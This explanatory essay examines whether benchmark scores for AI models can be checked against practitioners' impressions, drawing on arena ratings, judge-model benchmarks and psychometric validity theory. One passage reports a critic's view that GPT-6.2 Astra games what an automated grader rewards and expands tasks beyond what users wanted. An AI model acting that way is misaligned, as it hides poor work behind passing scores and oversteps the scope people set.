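# Practitioner impressions as a test of whether AI benchmarks are valid

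## What it means to check a benchmark against people's impressions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Developers print benchmark scores in their release announcements, and several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). People who work with the models form their own opinions, which do not always match the scores. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. Some practitioners conclude from such a mismatch that the benchmark is faulty. Whether that conclusion is justified is a question about measurement, and psychologists who build tests of ability and personality have faced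 versions of it for decades.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a recent case. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked it second on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above its predecessor and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It did especially well in science. Ten days later, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post that gathers test results and user reactions, reported that most of the feedback was negative. Mowshowitz wrote that the model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had partly conceded this at launch, saying that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

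The index may be too generous, because it leaves out much of what makes a model useful, or users may be too harsh, because they mostly ask for things on which extra ability in physics does not show. The score and the impression could also both be right. Mowshowitz does not dispute the model's intelligence but says it lacks wisdom. Some test results support the complaints. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better coding, but Artificial Analysis found no gain over the previous Astra on its index of coding tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 professional tasks and, in the same headline, called it bad at software engineering.

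### Constructs, criteria and ground truth

A construct is the ability or quality that a test's builders want to measure, such as coding skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes the term from the social sciences, where it means a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as one can measure height. Test builders therefore have to choose tasks on which success should depend on the construct, and then argue that it does. Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support treating the scores as a measure of the construct. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) distinguishes several forms of it. Face validity is whether the test looks like a test of the right thing, and content validity is whether its tasks cover every important aspect of it. Convergent validity is whether different tests of the same construct, such as mathematical reasoning,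 give similar results, and discriminant validity is whether they agree less with tests of something else.

When benchmark scores and people's impressions differ, the dispute is often about content validity, or whether the benchmark covers all of what it is meant to measure. GDPx has a section on alignment, which roughly means how far a model acts as people intend. Astra scored 37.6% there, four times the previous best, and its makers traced much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz finds Astra "pretty misaligned" because it pursues what an automated grader will reward and expands its assignments beyond what the user wanted. He took the high score as evidence against the metric. But a model could easily ask permission to open a patient's file and still misread what a programmer wants, so the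 two findings may concern different parts of the loosely defined concept of alignment.

A criterion is an outside measure used to check a test's scores, and criterion validity is how closely the scores agree with it or predict it. Psychologists call this concurrent validity when the test and criterion come from about the same time, for example when checking whether this month's coding scores match programmers' opinions of the same models this month. They call it predictive validity when the criterion comes later, for example when checking how well today's scores can be used to predict which model will save a team the most hours over the next quarter. The difference matters here because an impression can be either the criterion for a benchmark or another prediction to check against the hours saved.

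A criterion can itself be flawed. Criterion contamination occurs when a criterion is influenced by things it should not reflect. Several of the reactions to Astra that Mowshowitz collected are about OpenAI's advertisement for it, which viewers found sad. If that affected anyone's verdict on the model, the verdict was contaminated. Criterion deficiency occurs when a criterion misses something it should reflect. A person who uses Astra to tidy up emails will not notice that it has improved at physics. A criterion also needs reliability, meaning that repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. Under classical test theory, if the reliability of people's ratings is 0.5, even a perfect test can be expected to correlate with them at no more than the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. A weak correlation between a benchmark and users' opinions may therefore be due to flaws in the opinions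 rather than in the benchmark.

"Ground truth" is a much stronger term than "criterion". In machine learning it usually means the desired output that a test pairs with each input, and Eriksson and colleagues point out that people always help write it. This causes little trouble in arithmetic, where the answer to a sum is right whoever wrote it down. Calling users' impressions the ground truth claims the same standing for them. It implies that they are correct about each model without being checked against anything else, and that every disagreement is the benchmark's error. Calling them a criterion implies only that a disagreement between the two measures needs explaining.

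How far people's impressions can validate a benchmark depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A person's own answer settles whether they enjoyed working with Astra. Their impression is weaker evidence of whether Astra's code contained a security hole, because they may not know about it.

### Four kinds of impression

An impression is a person's overall judgement of a model, formed by using it or reading its answers, without a fixed scoring rule. There are at least four kinds, which differ in who is judging and what they have seen.

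A vibe-test is one person's informal trial of a model, which Itzhak and colleagues define by the tester's use of their own prompts and their own criteria for judging the replies. For example, Mo (2026) tried GPT-6.2 Astra for the Chinese technology site ifanr and concluded, in *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤*, that its many bad reviews had been a little unfair. Such a trial can fit the tester's own work better than any public benchmark, but it is a sample of one, and the tester normally knows which model is answering.

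The bad reviews that Mo was answering are public reaction, the many posts and complaints that follow a release. No researcher selects who takes part, and people with strong feelings are more likely to post. They have often read other people's posts first, and their annoyance at a price or a usage limit gets mixed up with their opinion of the model's answers.

Arena votes avoid some of this. An arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote, and its operators rank the models from the votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one. A visitor types any question, reads two answers side by side and picks one, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so a typical vote rests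 on one question and one pair of answers, and carries little information about what a model is like after a week on the same project.

A survey of expert users can ask about that week. It puts the same questions to a known group, such as the engineers at one company, about a model they have used in their jobs. Its organisers know who did not reply, which is impossible with public reaction. But respondents answer from memory, so vivid or recent episodes may weigh too heavily in their judgements, an effect called salience.

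Collecting more impressions does not change what kind of impressions they are. The essay *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* describes the human evaluations that companies run on their products as vibe checks outsourced to many people, and that seems right. Averaging more votes cancels out individual quirks, but it does not remove a taste or blind spot that most of the voters share.

The kinds can also produce different rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, but IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of arena results, listed it seventh overall for 16 to 22 November. OpenAI's models had shown a similar split before Astra came out. Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026) compared rankings for the first week of November and found that OpenAI's models did better on standardised tests than in people's preferences.

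### How an arena turns votes into ratings

Chiang and colleagues ask voters only which answer is better, because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same marking scheme. The result is a long record of wins and losses between pairs of models, many of which have met only a few dozen times. To get a ranking from it they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Each AI model receives a single number as its rating. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

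P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

If models A and B have equal ratings, the probability that A wins a vote is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's rating rises further above B's. A computer then searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, so one model's rating can be set to zero and the others measured relative to it.

The formula assumes that all the models lie on one line from worse to better. The odds that A beats B are exp(a − b), so the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. In the early Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its contests with an older GPT-4 (odds of about 2.1 to 1), and the older GPT-4 won 80% of its contests with the small model Mistral 7B (4 to 1). Multiplying these odds gives 8.5 to 1, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Mistral 7B about 89% of the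 time, and it won 90%. Other triples fit less well. Mistral Medium won 73% of its 51 contests with Llama 2 13B but only 60% of its 40 with the smaller Llama 2 7B, though with so few contests, chance could explain this.

Arenas publish their ratings on a larger scale, usually that of the Elo system from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gap in points must be multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576, before it goes into the formula. In the November ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. The 24-point gap converts to 0.138, so if the usual scale applies, voters would prefer the top model to the seventh in about 53 contests out of 100. Even Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, would beat the leader about 44 times out of 100. IT之家 cautions that differences within the margin of error count as ties,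 and that the ratings reflect users' preferences rather than an absolute measure of ability. So if a benchmark and an arena rank two leading models in opposite orders, that alone is weak evidence against the benchmark.

People who compare whole lists of models usually report a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for a complete reversal, with 0 meaning no relation. It ignores how large the gaps between models are, so swapping two neighbours lowers it by the same amount whether they are nearly equal or far apart.

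### Impressions in use, and what is in dispute

People's impressions already serve as a criterion for benchmarks in at least three ways. One is that benchmark builders report how well their rankings agree with those of an arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and offer a high rank correlation as evidence that the test works. This makes sense for tests such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which use a language model in place of a human judge. Chiang and colleagues class these two as human preference benchmarks, separate from those with a ground truth, such as multiple-choice exams. It is less obvious that a mathematics test should agree with people's votes.

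Users reject scores that contradict their experience, as Mowshowitz did with Astra's alignment result. In his talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026), who works at Arena, asks why models still disappoint people on real work even though scores keep rising. He answers that benchmarks don't measure some things, including whether a model rejects a false premise and whether it can satisfy an expert. AI developers survey their own staff when a new model does so well on the available tests that the results no longer show differences in ability. In some cases, they use the surveys to help decide whether the model has become dangerously capable.

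There are three common views about what a benchmark should be checked against. Some people choose impressions, because models exist to be useful to people, and think a benchmark has failed if its results do not match experienced users' impressions. Others would check both benchmarks and impressions against measured results, such as working code, hours saved and errors avoided. A third group thinks there is no single standard, because every kind of evidence has faults, and that confidence should come from agreement between kinds of evidence with different faults.

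Some of this disagreement is about values, and no experiment will settle what a model is for. A good deal of it, though, turns on matters of fact:

- When voters favour long and neatly formatted answers, do these help them, or do they merely look thorough? Arenas can apply style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how models would rank if their answers had equal length and formatting, but whether that removes a bias or a real merit depends on the answer.
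- Do raters notice factual errors, and do they notice sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy?
- Can people tell how large their uplift is, that is, how much more work, or more valuable work, they do with AI than without it?
- In past cases where users and tests disagreed and later evidence came in, which of them turned out to be right?
- How far do people agree with one another about the same model, and does it matter whether one asks experts or the general public?

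## The case for treating impressions as the standard

Those who treat impressions as the standard see a benchmark as a quick way to estimate what people will think of a model once they work with it.

The best argument for this view is that a model's usefulness depends on who is using it. *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* gives summaries as an example. One company may want summaries that stress certain aspects of a text, while another wants them within a fixed length, so the two would measure success differently. Luu applied similar reasoning to coding models in mid-2026, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He argues that an aggregate score would help him choose a model only if the tasks behind it matched his own in kind and proportion and he had to use one model for everything, and neither is true. When he asked people he trusts outside the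 AI labs how they judge a model, the answer was "generally just going on vibes" and listening to others who do the same.

Luu also looks at what people pay for. GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Opus models on most of these benchmarks for months, yet Anthropic's business grew much faster than OpenAI's in that time. OpenAI gave Luu's employer months of free use, but most of his colleagues kept using Claude. Buyers therefore did not choose models by their benchmark scores, but it is less clear that they chose by their experience of the models, since habit and existing tools also discourage switching.

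Hands-on use also reveals qualities that no test measures. Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* asks what multiple-choice test could measure "the ability to code a beautiful webpage", and calls human evaluation the leading labs' "gold standard". Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in making this claim. Some of these qualities take time to notice. In *vibe checks are all you need*, the engineer olshansky quotes the programmer Simon Willison as saying he needs a few weeks with a model to learn its strengths and weaknesses.

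Luu and a handful of people he asked, including some who prefer Claude, found that Opus 4.8 made up bad explanations during debugging more often than GPT-5.5 did. But two benchmarks on false information put Opus far ahead, and in one of them it detected 95% of the falsehoods. Luu suspects that the benchmarks measure something different from what goes wrong in real debugging. He also admits that his group may have been unlucky, and that finding out would take expensive experiments.

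Once a test's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to the test. A prompt that someone keeps private is safer, which is another argument for relying on impressions. olshansky cites the ease of overfitting to an official benchmark as a reason why "our subjective interaction with it is still what ultimately matters". Ruder, in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, expected people to rely less on public results and more on tests of their own use case, which institutions would keep private. ezyang (2025), in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, urges programmers to build a test from problems they have already given a model in their daily work.

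However, ezyang recommends a private benchmark. A secret test with an answer key is as safe from leaks as a secret prompt that its owner judges by feel, so the argument supports secrecy more than it supports impressions. Secrecy also doesn't prevent every kind of tuning. In a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, the writer Thane Ruthenis says that developers can easily game vibe checks by giving a model a better personality. He had been fooled himself by summaries from the research tool Deep Research, which seemed dense and intelligent until he found that most of them were poor.

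Defenders of impressions can also say that benchmarks themselves rest on people's judgement. One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* describes how OpenAI built GDPval, a test of professional work. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience devised projects that would take a person four to seven hours. AI models and other experts then did the projects, and a third group of experts graded the results.

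The choice of tasks can decide a ranking. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark of about 100 tasks, which each model attempts four times. According to Luu, on most tasks the best models either nearly always pass or nearly always fail, so the few remaining tasks determine the order. Changing a few tasks could put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in score, but a weaker reason to prefer impressions, because a user's week of work is also a small and arbitrary set of tasks.

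Luu's own trials show how badly a few runs can mislead. He tested "caveman mode", which makes a model answer in clipped language to save money. On one programming task, the average cost after two runs was $12.45 with caveman mode and $40.38 without it. After 50 runs, the averages were $17.97 and $24.21. He compares people who choose a model after one good result to superstitious gamblers.

### How users test models for themselves

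Itzhak and colleagues wanted to know what people do when they vibe-test, and whether a researcher could reproduce it. They first surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, nearly all of them technical people. Forty-two (82%) said they had vibe-tested a model. Of those who answered the question, 86% (apparently 38 of 44) had encountered a model that felt different from its benchmark scores. When asked what benchmarks fail to measure well, 61% chose fit with their workflow, 41% chose style, tone or personality, and 34% chose the handling of vague requests.

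These answers support the case for impressions less than they seem to. Itzhak and colleagues first showed respondents a definition of vibe-testing that mentioned usefulness for one's workflow, tone and the handling of ambiguity, which may have suggested the answers. Also, one surprising model is enough to put a person in the 86%. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how closely impressions matched published results, half of those who answered chose 5 or 6, fewer than a quarter chose 2 or 3, and nobody chose 1. And 92% counted correctness, which benchmarks with answer keys are best at measuring, among the things that matter most in a response, compared with 59% for clarity and 41% for workflow fit.

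The practitioners test models fairly loosely. About three-quarters try tasks from their own work and two-thirds compare different models' answers, but half improvise their prompts and only 10% have a consistent set.

Itzhak and colleagues then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete task and give an opinion of the result. Two language models identified and labelled the individual trials, and the researchers checked the output by hand. They chose the 40 for variety, so the collection shows what testers do but not how often.

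They drew up two lists from this material. The seven input dimensions describe the tester's prompt: the type of task, its complexity, its real-world setting, the specified role or audience, how much is left unsaid, how strict the constraints are, and whether material such as code is included. The eleven output dimensions, which describe how the tester compares and judges answers, include correctness, clarity, tone, the mental effort of reading an answer, its fit with the tester's workflow, the model's consistency from one run to the next, and "friction", meaning the model's resistance to what the user is trying to do.

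### A language model in the user's place

The last part of the study automates the process, starting from a short description of a user, such as an undergraduate with little Python who needs clear explanations. A language model turns the description into a profile and rewrites a benchmark problem as that user might put it, without changing the underlying task. Two models then answer the rewritten problem. If only one answer passes the benchmark's own tests, it wins. Otherwise, language models judge which answer the user would prefer on each of seven output dimensions, weighted according to the profile.

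Itzhak and colleagues wrote profiles of four such users and applied them to 100 short Python problems. As a control, they reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. The table gives the share of contests that GPT-5.1 won against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

| Simulated user | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
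| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B each solved more than nine in ten of the original problems, so the benchmark's scores hardly separate them. They differ almost entirely in how they answer. GPT-5.1 tends to be brief, while GPT-OSS-20B explains its answers as a tutor would, which suits the beginner when the prompt doesn't mention explanations. When the prompt asks for explanations, GPT-5.1 provides them and the beginner prefers it. Against the older GPT-4o, the share of contests in which the beginner preferred GPT-5.1 rose even more, from 9% with the original prompts to 94% with the personalised ones. Between two Qwen models, the beginner preferred the larger one in 54% of contests with both the original and the personalised prompts.

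Language models wrote the personalised prompts and judged the answers in place of real beginners and developers, so the reversals are changes in what language models predict such people would like. GPT-5.1 was also one of the judges. Excluding the votes of judges that were also being compared lowered GPT-5.1's share for the advanced developer from 58% to 40%, though its share for the beginner was still 72%.

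To check the judge models, Itzhak and colleagues had six graduate students compare some of the same answers. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the judges 89% of the time. On the personalised prompts, which produce the reversals, they agreed with the judges 50% of the time and with one another only 40%, no better than chance. There were only eight of these comparisons, and the students found the long answers exhausting to read. The researchers call this part inconclusive. Their experiment makes it plausible that the better model depends on who is asking and how, but real users would have to confirm it.

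### Benchmarks built to agree with arena votes

If impressions are the standard, people should trust a benchmark when its results reproduce them. In 2024 several research groups defended new benchmarks by arguing that their results matched arena votes, which stood in for impressions.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 500 demanding prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. They measured Arena-Hard's agreement with the arena as the average score over every pair of 20 models. A pair scores 1 if Arena-Hard and the arena both separate the two models with statistical confidence and rank them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either does not separate them.

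Arena-Hard reached 90.9%. MT-Bench, an older test with only 80 tasks, reached 26.6%. Its Spearman correlation with the arena was 0.90, so it ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it could seldom separate two of them with confidence.

The published percentages cannot be averages over all the pairs, though. Arena-Hard separated only 87.4% of them, and the rest score 0 by definition, so its average could be at most 87.4%. Li and colleagues probably left out pairs that the arena itself could not separate. Agreement also depended heavily on the judge, falling to 66.7% when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo. The highest figure, 98.6%, came from comparing the benchmark with votes on hard prompts, after statistically adjusting both the votes and the judge's verdicts for length and formatting.

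Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, repaired an existing test whose judge model favoured long answers. Simply telling one model to be concise or detailed had moved its score between 22.9% and 64.3%. They fitted this formula to the judge's decisions:

P(m beats b) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

Here m is the model under test, b is the fixed model it is compared with, and logistic is the Bradley-Terry curve, which turns a difference into a probability. The first term is the difference in quality between the models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the weight given to length. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less. The third term accounts for the difficulty γₓ of instruction x, which may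 affect the two models differently.

To estimate how the judge would have rated answers of equal length, Dubois and colleagues set the second term to zero and recalculated the score. With the same instructions to be concise or detailed, the score then ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, its Spearman correlation with the arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

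Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, took 1,024 tasks from logs of real conversations and gave the judge model a checklist for each. In the pairwise version, an answer gains 1 point for being much better than a rival's and half a point for being slightly better, and loses the same amounts for being worse. For the top models, these scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with arena ratings, where 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers lay exactly on a rising straight line. Lin and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.89 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, whose developers had reported 0.98. The two groups used different coefficients and different sets of models, so a difference of a few hundredths between two tests' correlations means very little.

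*MixEval* (2024) works differently. It draws questions with known answers from existing benchmarks and matches them to what people ask on the web. It lists its scores beside the arena's ratings, so one can work out a rank correlation by hand. These are eight leading models of May 2024, with ranks in brackets and d for the difference between a model's two ranks:

| Model | MixEval-Hard score | Arena rating | d² |
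|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7 (1) | 1287 (1) | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63.5 (2) | 1248 (4) | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 62.6 (3) | 1256 (3) | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 (4) | 1258 (2) | 4 |
| Yi-Large | 56.8 (5) | 1239 (5) | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.9 (6) | 1208 (6) | 0 |
| Qwen-Max | 55.8 (7) | 1184 (8) | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54.0 (8) | 1201 (7) | 1 |

The last column adds up to 10, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 10)/(8 × 63) = 0.88. On the ordinary, easier version of the test, the same models give a sum of 46 and a correlation of only 0.45, mainly because Qwen-Max ranks fourth on the test but last with voters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks sixth on the test but second with voters. Adding much weaker models to the list would probably raise both correlations, since test scores and votes are more likely to agree when models differ greatly in ability.

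All these numbers are now out of date. They describe models from 2023 and 2024, and Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench used GPT-4 Turbo as their judge, which would today be grading far stronger models. The benchmarks people kept sending Luu in mid-2026 were two coding tests, DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench. Judge models are still in use, as the study by Itzhak and colleagues shows.

### The circularity objection

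A test that agrees with votes can serve as a cheap substitute for them. Li and colleagues put the cost of Arena-Hard at $20 per model, whereas the arena needs thousands of visitors. The objection is that agreement cannot show anything more. If voters reward confident mistakes, the test that matches their votes best will also give high scores to confident mistakes, and its builders will count the match as a success. Builders also use agreement with votes to choose their methods. Li and colleagues tried four judge models and proposed combining two of them, partly because the pair matched the arena better than any single judge did.

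Someone who holds that impressions are the standard can accept all of this, because on that view the votes contain nothing to correct and a good copy should reproduce them exactly. But the people who built these tests did not go that far. Dubois and colleagues call the arena a "silver standard" and suspect that its voters attend more to surface features than to factual accuracy. Lin and colleagues let visitors to their leaderboard increase the penalty for long answers if they care more about brevity than about matching the arena. Anyone who thinks votes can be mistaken needs other evidence to show where, so votes cannot be their only standard.

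A better answer is that some of the agreement was not guaranteed. Dubois and colleagues removed the effect of length partly to stop developers from raising their scores with padding. This could have made the test agree less with the votes, but it seems to have made it agree more. *MixEval* scores models against answer keys, so the fact that its harder version ranks them much as voters do is some evidence that the voters were responding to ability.

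*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found less agreement of this kind. It compared the results of eight leading models on Arena-Hard, in Chatbot Arena, and on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other, and Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, while Arena-Hard correlated with them at 0.40 and 0.51 respectively.

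To find out what influenced the judge models' verdicts, they asked four of them to rate answers on style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict. A model's style rating predicted its overall score almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. In another experiment, changing one important fact in each of a model's answers, for example from "always" to "never", lowered its score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone with the facts intact lowered it by 96%.

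Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench, a measure that does not depend on preferences. Its results can differ widely from those of a preference-based measure such as Arena-Hard. One small model's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 after extra training on examples of preferred and rejected answers. On SOS-Bench, the same model gained 5.0 points for safety and 1.9 for instruction following (within the margin of error), and lost 1.8 for knowledge.

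Defenders of impressions can reply that these are faults of judge models. Feuer and colleagues did not show the false answers to human voters, and in their own figures, human votes correlate more strongly with the tests that have known answers than Arena-Hard does. All of these correlations are also very uncertain because they are based on only eight models. The usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.65 runs from about −0.1 to 0.93. Feuer and colleagues also grant that correlations between two kinds of test cannot show which kind to trust.

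This is a fair defence of the voters, but it weakens the case for validating tests by their agreement with votes. Arena-Hard closely matched the arena's ranking, but judges of the kind it uses hardly changed their verdicts when every answer contained a false statement. A close match with votes is therefore poor evidence that a test can detect factual errors. Finding out whether voters would have noticed the false statements requires showing such answers to people.

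## The case for measured results instead of impressions

A second view is that a benchmark should predict what people get done with a model, regardless of their impressions of the model. On this view, a coding test is valid if higher-scoring models write more usable code. If they don't, the test is invalid, even if every programmer who has tried the models agrees with its ranking.

The main argument for measured results is that impressions contain errors that a test can copy. Psychologists who help armies and companies choose recruits faced this problem decades before language models existed.

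### The criterion problem

The US military uses a set of aptitude tests called the ASVAB to select recruits and assign them to jobs. It used to check those tests mainly against training grades, which were easy to get and fairly reliable. But according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), those grades came largely from written exams. They were a deficient criterion because they missed skills such as handling equipment. They may also have been a contaminated one, because they may have depended more on verbal ability than the job did. People who are good at written exams tend to do well in both the aptitude tests and the training course, so scores and grades could agree closely and still be a poor guide to who would make a good mechanic.

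The criterion problem is psychologists' name for the difficulty of finding a sound measure of job performance. In 1949 Robert Thorndike described an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal of selecting or training someone. Nobody can measure this directly, so every criterion used in practice only approximates it. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, pointed out that there is generally no further standard for checking the criterion itself. Austin and Villanova (1992) reviewed 75 years of work on the subject in *The Criterion Problem*.

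An arena vote can be both deficient and contaminated. It is deficient as a guide to long projects because it usually rests on a single exchange, and it is contaminated if the visitor picks an answer for tidy headings that add nothing to it. The National Research Council adds that contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant factor also affects the test being examined. For example, if a benchmark's judge model also gave higher scores for tidy headings, the benchmark would agree more closely with the votes and look better than it is.

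### The halo effect

Edward Thorndike, Robert's father, described another source of contamination, the halo effect, in 1920. He noticed that when superiors rated soldiers on separate qualities, the ratings rose and fell together, as if a general opinion of the man had influenced all of them. *Procedures in employment psychology* reports some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, his ratings of their intelligence correlated 0.51 with his ratings of their physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Among eight judges, ratings of general ability as an officer and of flying ability, a far more specialised skill, had an average correlation of 0.67.

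Users of AI models could easily do the same. Someone who finds a model pleasant may assume it is accurate without checking. If GPT-6.2 Astra keeps misinterpreting a user's requests, that user may decide it is bad at mathematics too.

High correlations between ratings of different qualities don't prove a halo effect, though. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a later review, argues that researchers had failed to separate illusory halo from true halo, in which the qualities really go together. This distinction is especially important for AI models, because a better-trained model is often better at coding, writing and mathematics. A user who gives a model high marks for everything may be right. Finding out requires a separate record of how accurate the model's answers were, so even a study of the halo effect needs measured results.

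### Why agreement with votes can select the wrong test

A small calculation shows how much damage contamination can do. Suppose that AI models differ in the quality of their work, Q, and in their style, S. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Voters respond to both:

V = 0.6Q + 0.8S.

The variance of V is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the correlation between votes and quality is the weight on Q, 0.60. A test that measured only quality, and measured it perfectly, would also correlate 0.60 with votes. A test that gives quality and style equal weight, M = (Q + S)/√2, has a correlation with votes of (0.6 + 0.8)/√2 = 0.99. Dividing by √2 keeps the variance of M at 1.

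A developer who keeps whichever test agrees best with votes will choose the one that mixes quality and style, although its correlation with quality is only 0.71. Even a test of style alone would agree with votes better than the perfect test of quality would.

By comparison, a crude measure of results is O = 0.6Q + 0.8E, where E is luck unrelated to quality or style, such as whether a client was in a hurry.

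| Test | Correlation with votes (V) | Correlation with results (O) | Correlation with quality (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Style only | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Equal mix | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Results and votes both correlate 0.60 with quality in this example. But with enough models, results would rank the three tests correctly, because luck does not affect the tests. Supporters of measured results can therefore admit that their measures are noisy, as long as the noise is unrelated to whatever contaminates the benchmarks.

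The weights are invented, and the example assumes that style is worth nothing to the user. If a clear layout helps people use an answer, some of S belongs in Q, and a test of correctness alone misses part of quality. Still, the example shows why a very high correlation with arena votes, such as length-controlled AlpacaEval's 0.98, does not by itself prove that a test measures quality.

### Benchmarks that judge finished work

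Several newer benchmarks try to measure results directly by giving models whole pieces of work and judging what they hand in.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals in 44 occupations. For the 220 published tasks, experts rank two or more unlabelled deliverables, such as spreadsheets or slide decks, and spend more than an hour on each comparison on average. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate of wins and ties against the professionals, at 47.6%. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

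Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so style mattered to these experts too. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check both its facts and its layout removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. It would be odd to say that appearance contaminated the experts' judgments, because a client who pays for a report can reasonably object to black squares in it.

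*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Most came from online job platforms, and the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators see the client's brief, the professional's work and the AI's work. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

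In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were obvious, such as eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

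FrontierCode covers only software. It tests whether the maintainer of an open-source project, the person who decides what goes into its code, would merge a model's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the first version. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They also listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, called blockers, and the lesser faults that would only count against it.

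Grading is automatic. The grader runs tests on the model's code and checks that the model has not altered unrelated files. It also runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, and a language model reviews qualities such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and other changes are scored by how many of the weighted criteria they meet.

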